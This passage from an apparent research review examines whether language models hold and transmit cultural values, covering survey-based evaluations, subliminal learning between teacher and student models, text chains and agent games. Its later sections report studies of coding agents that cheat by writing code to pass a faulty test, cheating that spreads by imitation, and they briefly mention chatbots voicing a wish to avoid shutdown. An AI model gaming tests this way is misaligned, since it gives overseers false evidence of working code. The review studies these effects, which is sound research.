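Khan and colleagues show that answers change, but they don't separate the causes. Nguyen and Ahmad did this for the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. They asked 12 models each question ten times with the same prompt, changing only the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). They then used 30 different prompts, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For model $m$ and question $q$, the noise-to-signal ratio is

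$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The ratio's numerator is the sum of the standard deviations of the model's answers across seeds and across prompts. Its denominator, which Nguyen and Ahmad call the cultural signal, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. For example, if a model's ratings of abortion have a standard deviation of 0.5 across seeds and 1 across prompts, and the models' average ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. If the ratio is above 1, a single answer can't reliably distinguish the model from the average model.

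The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%), with a median of 0.87. Adding the two kinds of noise is cautious, since combining them as independent errors would give a smaller total and might bring some ratios below 1. The ratio exceeded 1 on six of ten questions for GPT-4o, two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and none for Qwen2.5-3B. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

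The name "cultural signal" is misleading because the quantity measures how much models differ from one another and doesn't involve countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, the signal would be close to zero and the ratios could be very large, even if every model's answers were fairly stable and far from those of every country. Adding one model with very different answers would lower all the ratios without making any model's answers more stable.

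To decide whether a model is closer to Finland than to Jordan, an evaluator should compare how much the model's answers vary between prompts with the difference between those countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 alternative prompts. But its answers had a standard deviation of only 1.23 on a ten-point scale, and national averages on this question can differ by more than six points. Variation of this size could change which of several similar countries is nearest, but is much less likely to make a model that resembles the most accepting countries look like Iran.

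On average, both the friendly and the combative prompts pushed models further towards secular and self-expression values. The broad finding that models lean that way therefore still holds, but the claim that a model's nearest country is Finland, rather than Sweden or the Netherlands, needs much more support.

Llama 3.1-8B declined to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts. This consistent refusal may reflect the developer's training more clearly than a rating of 5 would, but refusals cannot be plotted on the map.

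Nguyen and Ahmad describe their ratio as a test of reliability only. A model could pass on all ten questions even if its answers had nothing to do with what the questions measure in people.

### Answers that match only on average

One sign of a value is that it shapes several answers at once. For example, people's views on religion correlate with their views on working mothers. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) tested whether four small models reproduce such correlations, using 143 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS).

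The first finding was that technical settings strongly affect a model's answers. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering and chose each word at random according to its probability, its answers had a mean squared difference of 0.022 from American averages, which is within the range of differences between Western countries (up to 0.024). When it always chose the most probable word, the difference was 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the most dissimilar pair of countries in the study.

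Libovický then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for each country and across repeated runs for each model. The distance between two countries' sets of correlations was between 0.64 and 0.95, but Mistral's distance from the Americans was 1.62 in the setting where its average answers closely matched theirs. Mistral's answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's are. This may be partly because the model completed the questionnaire in one conversation and could see its earlier replies. A model can therefore match Americans' average answers without combining answers the way Americans do.

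### What a model favors and what it knows

Estimates of public opinion seem much steadier. When Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) reworded their prompts in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, the new percentages correlated with the original ones at above 0.96. Daryani and colleagues, whose models placed countries fairly accurately by reporting percentages, cite this check.

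These findings are compatible because a question about Jordanians' opinions has a correct answer, which stays the same however the evaluator words it. A model that has learned the answer can be consistent by giving it each time. When the evaluator asks what the model itself thinks about working mothers, no outside fact determines the answer, and the model may use the wording or the order of the options as a cue. The lower consistency that Kamal and colleagues found on value questions fits this explanation.

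The way researchers read out a model's answer also introduces errors unrelated to values. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* had models simulate a biased coin. The models were much more accurate when they stated the probabilities, or wrote out 30 flips, than when the researchers read the probabilities the models assigned to the next word.

The reported percentages may be less steady than they appear, because a correlation can stay high while all the answers shift in the same direction. A fair comparison would apply the same rewordings to both tasks and score them the same way.

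*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* asks the same 101 World Values Survey questions in different ways. It measures how far each of the model's answers is from the answers of people in a given country, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Model | Default answer in English | Told that the user is from the country | Answering as a person from the country | Predicting such a person's answer |
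|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

Prediction was the most accurate method for every model except Claude, for which naming the country helped about equally in all three forms. Even a perfect predictor would not score 0 where people disagree. For the Iraqi sample, for example, the best single answer about working mothers is "agree", which still scores 0.27.

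Some survey designs make it hard to separate a model's preferences from its knowledge. Liu and colleagues also asked models for percentages without naming any population, and treated the replies as the models' own opinions. But a reply that 30% choose the first option could reflect either the model's own uncertainty or its estimate for people in general.

### One profile or many traits

Evaluators who compare a model with a group, such as a country, usually assume that the model has a single profile. If GPT-4o's answers are closest to Finland's only when the prompt has a certain tone and the options come in a certain order, "Finnish values" describes the test at least as much as the model. Evaluators can reduce the problem by averaging over many prompts and reporting the spread, but they then have to choose the prompts, and the average may not describe the model in any real conversation.

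Under the transmission definition, a model doesn't need a single profile. A person can know a polite greeting and a rude one and use them in different company. Similarly, a model may have learned several views about working mothers from the people who wrote its training text, and may express different ones in different contexts.

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, propose that a model is more like a superposition of perspectives than an individual with fixed values. They gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT questionnaires by Schwartz and Hofstede, preceded by or presented in contexts that seemed irrelevant to the questions. In one experiment, the model first had a short conversation about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes. In others, it read a Wikipedia paragraph about a type of music, or saw the questions laid out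 as computer code. The topic of conversation affected scores on all ten of Schwartz's values and all six of Hofstede's dimensions. For instance, the model scored higher on indulgence after telling jokes than after correcting grammar.

The idea of superposed perspectives is hard to refute if every change of answer counts as a new perspective, but it can be tested if each perspective has to produce a coherent set of answers. Libovický's results on that test are mixed. Mistral's answers were coherent, but too rigidly so, and resembled a caricature more than the range of people in a country.

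Context also gives only imprecise control over which perspective a model expresses. Kovač and colleagues told 16 models to answer as someone with particular values, then subtracted the average score for the other values from the average for the intended ones. On this scale, where 1 would be perfect control, one version of GPT-3.5 reached 0.68 for Schwartz's personal values but no more than 0.19 for Hofstede's cultural dimensions. This may be because Hofstede's questions about job security and free time don't obviously concern "individualism".

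Under the transmission definition, some kinds of instability are more of a problem than others. If a model's answer about mothers changes after a conversation about religion, the model may be drawing on different things people have written. If the answer changes because "disagree" moved from third to second in the list of options, the model is probably responding to the position, and neither answer is good evidence of a learned view. Evaluators should therefore remove the effects of order, for example by averaging over different orders, before interpreting the effects of context. Even then, a shift with the topic would not prove that the model learned several views from other people.

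### A culture of the machines' own

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have a "machine culture" unlike any human one. Brinkmann and colleagues had used the term for culture that machines mediate or generate, but Hu and colleagues use it for regularities in models' behaviour that arise from training. They deny that these regularities are beliefs, values or stable ways of thinking.

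The study compared American models (GPT-4o for text and DALL-E 3 for images) with Chinese ones (ERNIE 4.5 and iRAG-1.0), using prompts in English and Chinese. The eight tasks came from research on cultural differences. In one, the model picks which two of "seagull", "sky" and "dog" go together. East Asians more often match by relationship, pairing the seagull with the sky, while Americans more often match by category, pairing it with the dog. GPT-4o matched by relationship more often than ERNIE did. Prompting in Chinese had no overall effect on this task, though it made ERNIE match by relationship less often.

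Other results were mixed. DALL-E 3 added more objects to its landscapes than iRAG-1.0 did, which is also a pattern associated with East Asians, but ERNIE mentioned more background objects than GPT-4o when describing a picture. When asked in English how often it would ideally feel calm and similar emotions, ERNIE scored the maximum of 5 in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a relentlessly positive "service persona".

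The results are good evidence against predicting a model's answers from its developer's nationality or the language of the prompt, but much weaker evidence for a machine culture. With one text model and one image model from each country, the study can't separate national differences from differences between products. The drawings and descriptions that seem to contradict each other also came from different models. Each task had only one prompt in each language, although Hu and colleagues cite evidence that small changes in format can alter the results. Other models coded the pictures and open-ended replies, and no human checked their coding. The study also didn't test versions of the models from before preference training, which would show whether that training produced the service persona.

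If culture requires agreement within a group, models would need to resemble one another to share a culture. GPT-4o and ERNIE differed significantly on most of these tasks. The ten models in Pothugunta and Lalor's study agreed more than people did on some subjects but less on others.

The transmission definition doesn't require beliefs, so ERNIE's uniform enthusiasm could count as culture if the model learned it from human raters who preferred cheerful replies. But it would then be a poor example of a culture that belongs only to machines, because it came from people.

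## Experiments in which models learn values and pass them on

To find out whether human raters made ERNIE so cheerful, a researcher would have to train one copy of the model with raters who reward cheerful replies and another with raters who don't, then compare the two. Evaluation under the transmission definition works this way, with the researcher changing only the examples a learner sees and checking whether its behaviour changes.

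Researchers have run experiments on models that learn from people, models that learn from other models, and people who learn from machines. Most of the experiments show that something was passed on, but it was often a style, habit or skill rather than a value.

### Changing the training material

Bhatia and colleagues changed the example conversations used to train a model and measured its position on immigration without comparing it with any country's. Two other studies from 2025 also changed the training material, but they judged success by comparison with countries.

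Adilazuarda and colleagues found that their Llama versions trained on survey answers had no clear advantage on their own cultures. They suspected that survey answers were the wrong training material, because people often behave differently from the values they report, so they added two sources to the World Values Survey (WVS) answers: Wikipedia articles about each culture's customs and history, and the etiquette scenarios in NormAd. They tested the resulting Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on 68,607 texts, grouped by language and country, that annotators had labelled as offensive or not. The table shows how distinct the ten versions of each model were, on a scale where a version scores 1 if it does best on its own culture.

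| Training material | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| WVS and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| WVS and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that narratives make the versions more distinct, but only NormAd did so for all three models. NormAd also raised Llama's average score for recognising offensive language from 30 to 41 out of 100, but hardly changed the other two models' scores.

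The measure of distinctiveness has a flaw. If $M_{ij}$ is the score on culture $j$'s test of the version trained on culture $i$, and there are $n$ cultures, the measure is

$$D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}$$

A Korean version that scores 30 on the Korean test, where the best version scores 40, contributes 0.75 to $D$. But if all ten versions behaved identically, each would tie for best on every test, and $D$ would be 1. A high value can therefore mean either that training taught the versions ten different cultures or that it barely changed them. The second explanation could account for Qwen's 0.92 after training on survey answers.

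Better scores don't always reflect better knowledge of values. Training a base Llama model on survey data raised its average score from 23.8 to 27.2 and cut the share of unusable replies from 20% to 15%. Adilazuarda and colleagues think the model had mainly become better at following instructions.

In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) based their training method on how people learn from one another. The psychologist Michael Tomasello distinguishes learning by imitation, instruction and collaboration, and they tried to reproduce the first two. A large Llama model played both people in invented conversations, with settings adapted to each culture, so a bar in London might become a teahouse in Suzhou. A model then wrote notes on what each speaker intended and whether the culture expected it. They trained smaller models to continue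 the conversations, as a form of imitation, and to write the notes, as a form of instruction.

To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues had the models answer 44 WVS questions in the personas of 1,000 real respondents each from Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's answers and the country's, so lower is better.

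| Training | Distance from survey answers | Exact matches with the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6% |
| Conversations about maths problems | 0.582 | 32.6% |
| Notes on intentions only | 0.604 | 31.2% |
| Invented conversations only | 0.570 | 34.5% |
| Invented conversations and notes | 0.511 | 39.7% |

The maths conversations are a useful control, because almost any further training changes a model's answers. Training on them reduced the distance from the survey by about a fifth as much as the full method did. The invented conversations alone did only slightly better than maths, so most of the gain came from combining them with the notes. The method didn't work for every model. A Qwen model of similar size started at 0.482, already closer to the survey than the Llama was after training, and finished slightly further away at 0.488.

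These models learned from another model rather than from Chinese or Mexican people. Liu and colleagues described each culture to the large model using Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart-Welzel map, and its output reflected what it associated with those descriptions. According to one of the notes, a speaker wants to seem humble, as Chinese culture expects towards someone of higher status. Zhou and colleagues warn that such statements about a group may be stereotypes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk and would like to use real conversations. The Inglehart-Welzel map also comes from the WVS, so the training and the test are not fully independent.

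Both studies changed what a model learned from, as the transmission definition requires, but used national data to judge whether it had learned the right values. National data are a sensible benchmark for a developer adapting a chatbot to Mexico, but a researcher testing whether conversations can teach a model a value does not need them. She could train one copy of the model on conversations in which grandparents object to a mother taking a job and another on conversations in which they approve, then ask both copies about working mothers.

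Such a test might still give mixed results. According to Liu and colleagues, Rochelle Choenni and others found that further training on texts such as news and the Bible changed models' values, but not reliably toward those of a chosen culture.

### From a teacher model to a student model

Models often learn from text that other models wrote. Bhatia and colleagues' Llama, for example, became more neutral about immigration when it learned from GPT-3.5 replies that were visibly neutral. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass from one model to another through text that doesn't mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

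Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with smaller public models. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded replies containing anything else, then trained a second copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists without showing it the instruction about the animal. Researchers measure the effect by asking the student about its preferences. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), for example, uses 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and counts how many replies express the teacher's trait.

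Students did pick up their teachers' preferences, but only under some conditions. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves a model's own weights alone and adjusts a small number of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many. The effect was strongest at medium ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, which told the student that it was Qwen, told it that it was ChatGPT, or was empty. At a rank of 32, students whose teachers loved wolves mentioned wolves in these shares of their replies:

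| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of replies. When the training and test prompts differed, the result depended mainly on the test prompt, which suggests that little of the preference carried over. An evaluator who tested the first student without a system prompt would probably conclude that it had learned nothing about wolves.

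Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an unstable way to transmit behaviour. Their explanation may not cover every case, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them.

The student seems to learn largely from how often certain numbers appear. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with artificial lists of resampled numbers. In very small models, the artificial lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect. The student may also end up with a different preference from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers traits such as having emerald as a favourite colour, and found that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

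A liking for wolves is a trivial preference, but the student got it from another model's outputs, so it counts as culture under the wording in *Machine Culture* if models are individuals. The related trait is less clearly culture, because the teacher caused a preference that it hadn't been told to have. The same doubt applies to chatbots that express a desire to avoid being shut down.

These experiments also show that reading the training data may not reveal where a model's value came from. A researcher who searched the number lists for opinions about animals would find none. She could discover the lists' influence only by training students on lists from different teachers and comparing the students.

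### Texts passed along a chain

In 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied how people change what they pass on, using a procedure similar to the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) replaces the people with language models. The paper adopts the transmission definition of culture and notes that research on cultural alignment uses the word differently.

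They started with 20 texts written by people, including scientific abstracts. A model received a text with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. Another copy of the model then received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. With six models, three instructions and five repeats, this produced 1,800 chains. At each step, the researchers used automatic tools to measure four properties of the text:

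- **Toxicity:** the probability that the text is rude or disrespectful, from 0 to 1.
- **Positivity:** how positive its words are, from −1 to 1.
- **Difficulty:** roughly how many years of schooling a reader needs.
- **Length:** the number of characters.

Perez and colleagues wanted to know whether texts that start out different become more alike. Followers of Dan Sperber call the state that such texts drift towards an attractor. For each property, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start:

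$$x_{\text{end}}=I+s\,x_{\text{start}}$$

If another chain begins where the last one ended, the same equation applies again. When $s$ is between −1 and 1, the values settle at the point where the start and the end are equal:

$$x^*=\frac{I}{1-s}$$

The attractor's position is $I/(1-s)$, and its strength is $1-s$. Suppose that texts that start with a positivity of −1 end at 0.2, and texts that start at 1 end at 0.6. Then the intercept $I$ is 0.4 and the slope $s$ is 0.2, so the attractor is at 0.5 with a strength of 0.8. Another 50 steps would bring the two groups to 0.44 and 0.52.

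Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. Other properties changed in different directions depending on the model. For example, texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. The first step often didn't predict the later ones. When the models were told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral's texts were less toxic than those of a small Llama model after one step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. Someone who tested only single replies would therefore have chosen the more toxic model for a long chain.

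Telling models to continue a text produced the strongest attractors, and telling them to rephrase it produced the weakest. Part of this difference follows from how the measure works. Strength measures how completely a chain loses its starting point, so a model that ignored its input and always wrote the same kind of text would have an attractor of strength 1. A model that continues a story does not have to repeat it, so the original soon drops out. A strong attractor could therefore appear even if little is transmitted from one model to the next.

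An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024), arranged ten agents (copies of a model that each write separately) in networks. For ten generations, the agents made up stories after reading their neighbours' latest ones. Stories became alike fastest when every agent could read every other agent's stories. When the agents formed two tightly connected groups, the stories became alike in clusters. This is the beginning of something like a tradition in Heyes's sense, because the agents in a group came to resemble one another by reading one another's work. The researchers ran each network only five times and call the results preliminary.

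The properties measured in these studies are not values, since toxicity and positivity describe how a text sounds, and a polite story can defend any view of family life. But the same method could track a value. A researcher could start chains with stories that approve or disapprove of a working mother, and have readers judge after each step what the story implies about her. If both kinds of story ended up approving of her, the model would have reversed the message of the disapproving ones, regardless of how it answers direct questions about working mothers.

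### Strategies handed down in a game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied something closer to a social norm in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. They adopted Richerson and Boyd's definition of culture but left out its reference to species. Their experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old models, so the results matter more as history than as a description of current models.

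Twelve agents played the Donor Game, which economists use to study generosity between strangers. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In each round, agents were paired, and one agent, the donor, decided how much to give the other, the recipient, who received twice that amount. If everyone gives generously, everyone becomes richer, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its units. Donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round and what some earlier players had given before that, so agents could earn a reputation for generosity.

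After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived and six new ones joined. The new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice and wrote their own by modifying them. This continued for ten generations, and the researchers ran the experiment five times with each model. They measured cooperation by the agents' average wealth at the end of each generation.

Cooperation grew in three of Claude's five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs where cooperation failed. Small differences at the start may have decided the outcome, though five runs are too few to be sure. GPT-4o's agents became less generous in all five runs. In one of them, an agent in the first generation planned to start by giving 20%, while an agent in the tenth planned to give 6%.

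Vallinder and Hughes then let donors spend units to reduce a recipient's wealth, since experiments with people have found that punishment can support cooperation. Claude's agents grew richer on average with this option, although they almost never used it. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

The growth of cooperation doesn't show that the agents learned generosity from their predecessors. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Some of the change may therefore come from each model's tendency to revise advice in a certain direction. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and suggest testing new agents against a fixed population. Another useful comparison would be with new agents that receive no advice, like the pigeons that flew alone in Sasaki and Biro's experiment.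 Vallinder and Hughes varied the size of the benefit and the amount of information about reputation, but new agents received advice in every version.

### A forbidden shortcut

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) has better controls and uses recent models. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An agent could submit honest code and fail, report the problem, or break the instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which Vaid counted as cheating.

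In one experiment, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect also appeared in other OpenAI models and in two small open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

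Vaid then placed OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had passed. One agent had instructions to cheat in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In networks where the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Across all networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

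The comparison between 44% and 2% is weak evidence of copying, because Vaid chose only the first cheater in each network. Later cheaters may have clustered for other reasons, such as working on a problem that was easy to cheat on. The comparison between 94% and 4% has the same weakness, because Vaid didn't control whether those agents' teammates cheated. In a later experiment, Vaid set the number of accepted cheats in the record, so clustering can't explain the result. Adding one accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna.

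It is harder to tell whether the agents learned a norm, that this team tolerates cheating, or just a technique that works. Several results support the norm. Agents copied the same cheat more often when the record marked it as accepted, and some gave the acceptance as their reason. When the record stated that an audit had later reversed the acceptance, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. But most agents still copied it, and even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one went on to cheat. Agents that cheated despite these signs of disapproval may have learned only that the technique works.

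Some agents also cheated without copying anybody. Of 68 agents that had no teammates and were told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents that had an empty record and weren't told this, 4 cheated. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none of the agents with an empty record did. An evaluator who counted every cheat in a network as social learning would overestimate how much the agents had learned from one another.

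The habit of cheating carried over to new problems within a conversation, but hardly at all beyond it. Among agents that continued to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The agents' weights never changed, so whatever they learned existed only in the text they could read.

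### From machines to people

People can learn from machines too, as Go players did from AlphaGo. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, reproduced this in an experiment with 1,155 people. The participants moved through a network of points connected by links, each of which added to or subtracted from their score. Most people avoided links that cost them 50 points. But taking three of these losses early gave access to links worth 400 points, so the best possible score in ten moves was

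$$7\times400-3\times50=2650$$

Someone who always took the most attractive next link could earn at most 2,000.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three players in the first generation were small programs that had learned the task by trial and error. The other 15 contained only people. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before trying on their own. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

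In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy of taking early losses, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with machines, people learned it at once, mainly because 90% of the first learners chose a machine to copy. The last generation, whose members had never watched a machine, still used the strategy in nine of the 15 populations, but it died out in the other six.

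Participants also described their strategies in writing, but the next generation didn't see these descriptions. In the populations that began with machines, 30% to 50% of people in each later generation mentioned accepting losses. This suggests that many of them understood the strategy and weren't just repeating moves. Every participant solved new networks, so memorising a route would not have helped.

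The machines' influence faded with time. People in the generation after the machines scored about 405 points more than their counterparts in the all-human populations, but by the last generation the difference had fallen to 229. Whether a population counted as keeping the strategy depended on its best players' scores, so it could count even if most of its members didn't use the strategy.

This experiment has the clearest comparison of any in this section, but we can't assume that values would spread the same way. Participants chose whom to copy by looking at scores, and the strategy did earn more points. Brinkmann and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the strategy failed to spread or persist when learners were bad at telling who was successful. Opinions, such as those about working mothers, don't come with scores. A chatbot might still change people's opinions, for instance by being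 persuasive or by repeating the same view to millions of users, but showing this would take a different experiment. The machines in this experiment were also not language models, and they gave no explanations.

Bots can influence people without passing on their own behaviour or values. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes research in which a few bots that behaved at random helped people coordinate in a network, but the people didn't learn random behaviour from them. To show that a chatbot passed on a value, a researcher would need to find that its users moved towards the view it expressed, and that users of a chatbot with the opposite view moved the other way.

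### Values, habits and culture

A value should guide behaviour in more than one situation. By this standard, the cheating in the large networks was at most a habit, because it stopped with the first problem. Agents that cheated again later in the same conversation come closer to having a value, but both problems were the same kind of programming task. Generosity in the Donor Game looks more like a value, but every agent had instructions to become as rich as possible, so giving may have been only a means to that end. Taking early losses is a skill rather than a value. The liking for wolves would be a weak example even if it didn't depend on the system prompt. Bhatia and colleagues came closest to measuring a value, because they averaged a model's replies to many questions on each topic.

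Whether something is a value is a separate question from whether it is culture, because skills and habits can be cultural too. The table applies different accounts of culture to the four cases in which something spread through a group.

| What spread | Acquired from others? | Do groups differ because their members learned from one another? | Do most members share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar stories | Yes | Apparently, in the network with two groups | Increasingly |
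| Generosity in the Donor Game | Perhaps partly | Unclear, since runs also began differently | Unclear |
| Cheating in large networks | Often, but some agents cheated unprompted | Only during the first problem | No |
| Taking early losses | Yes, from machines and then from people | Yes | Not necessarily |

Under the transmission definition, Vaid's cheating counts as culture wherever one agent got it from another, even if it lasted only briefly. Helen's warning about the hot coffee counts for the same reason.

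Heyes's second sense, tradition, does require a difference between groups that social learning explains. Taking early losses meets this requirement, because the researchers randomly assigned people to populations and the populations with machines later behaved differently. The strategy is not cumulative culture, since it didn't improve as people passed it on.

If culture requires agreement, 30% of a network is not enough, but the teams in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat might qualify. If culture means shared meanings, the most interesting part of Vaid's study would be how agents interpreted the word "accepted". An automatic check assigned that label based only on whether the code passed the tests, but many agents read it as permission. None of the agents had a way of life in any fuller sense, because each existed for only one task or a short series of tasks.
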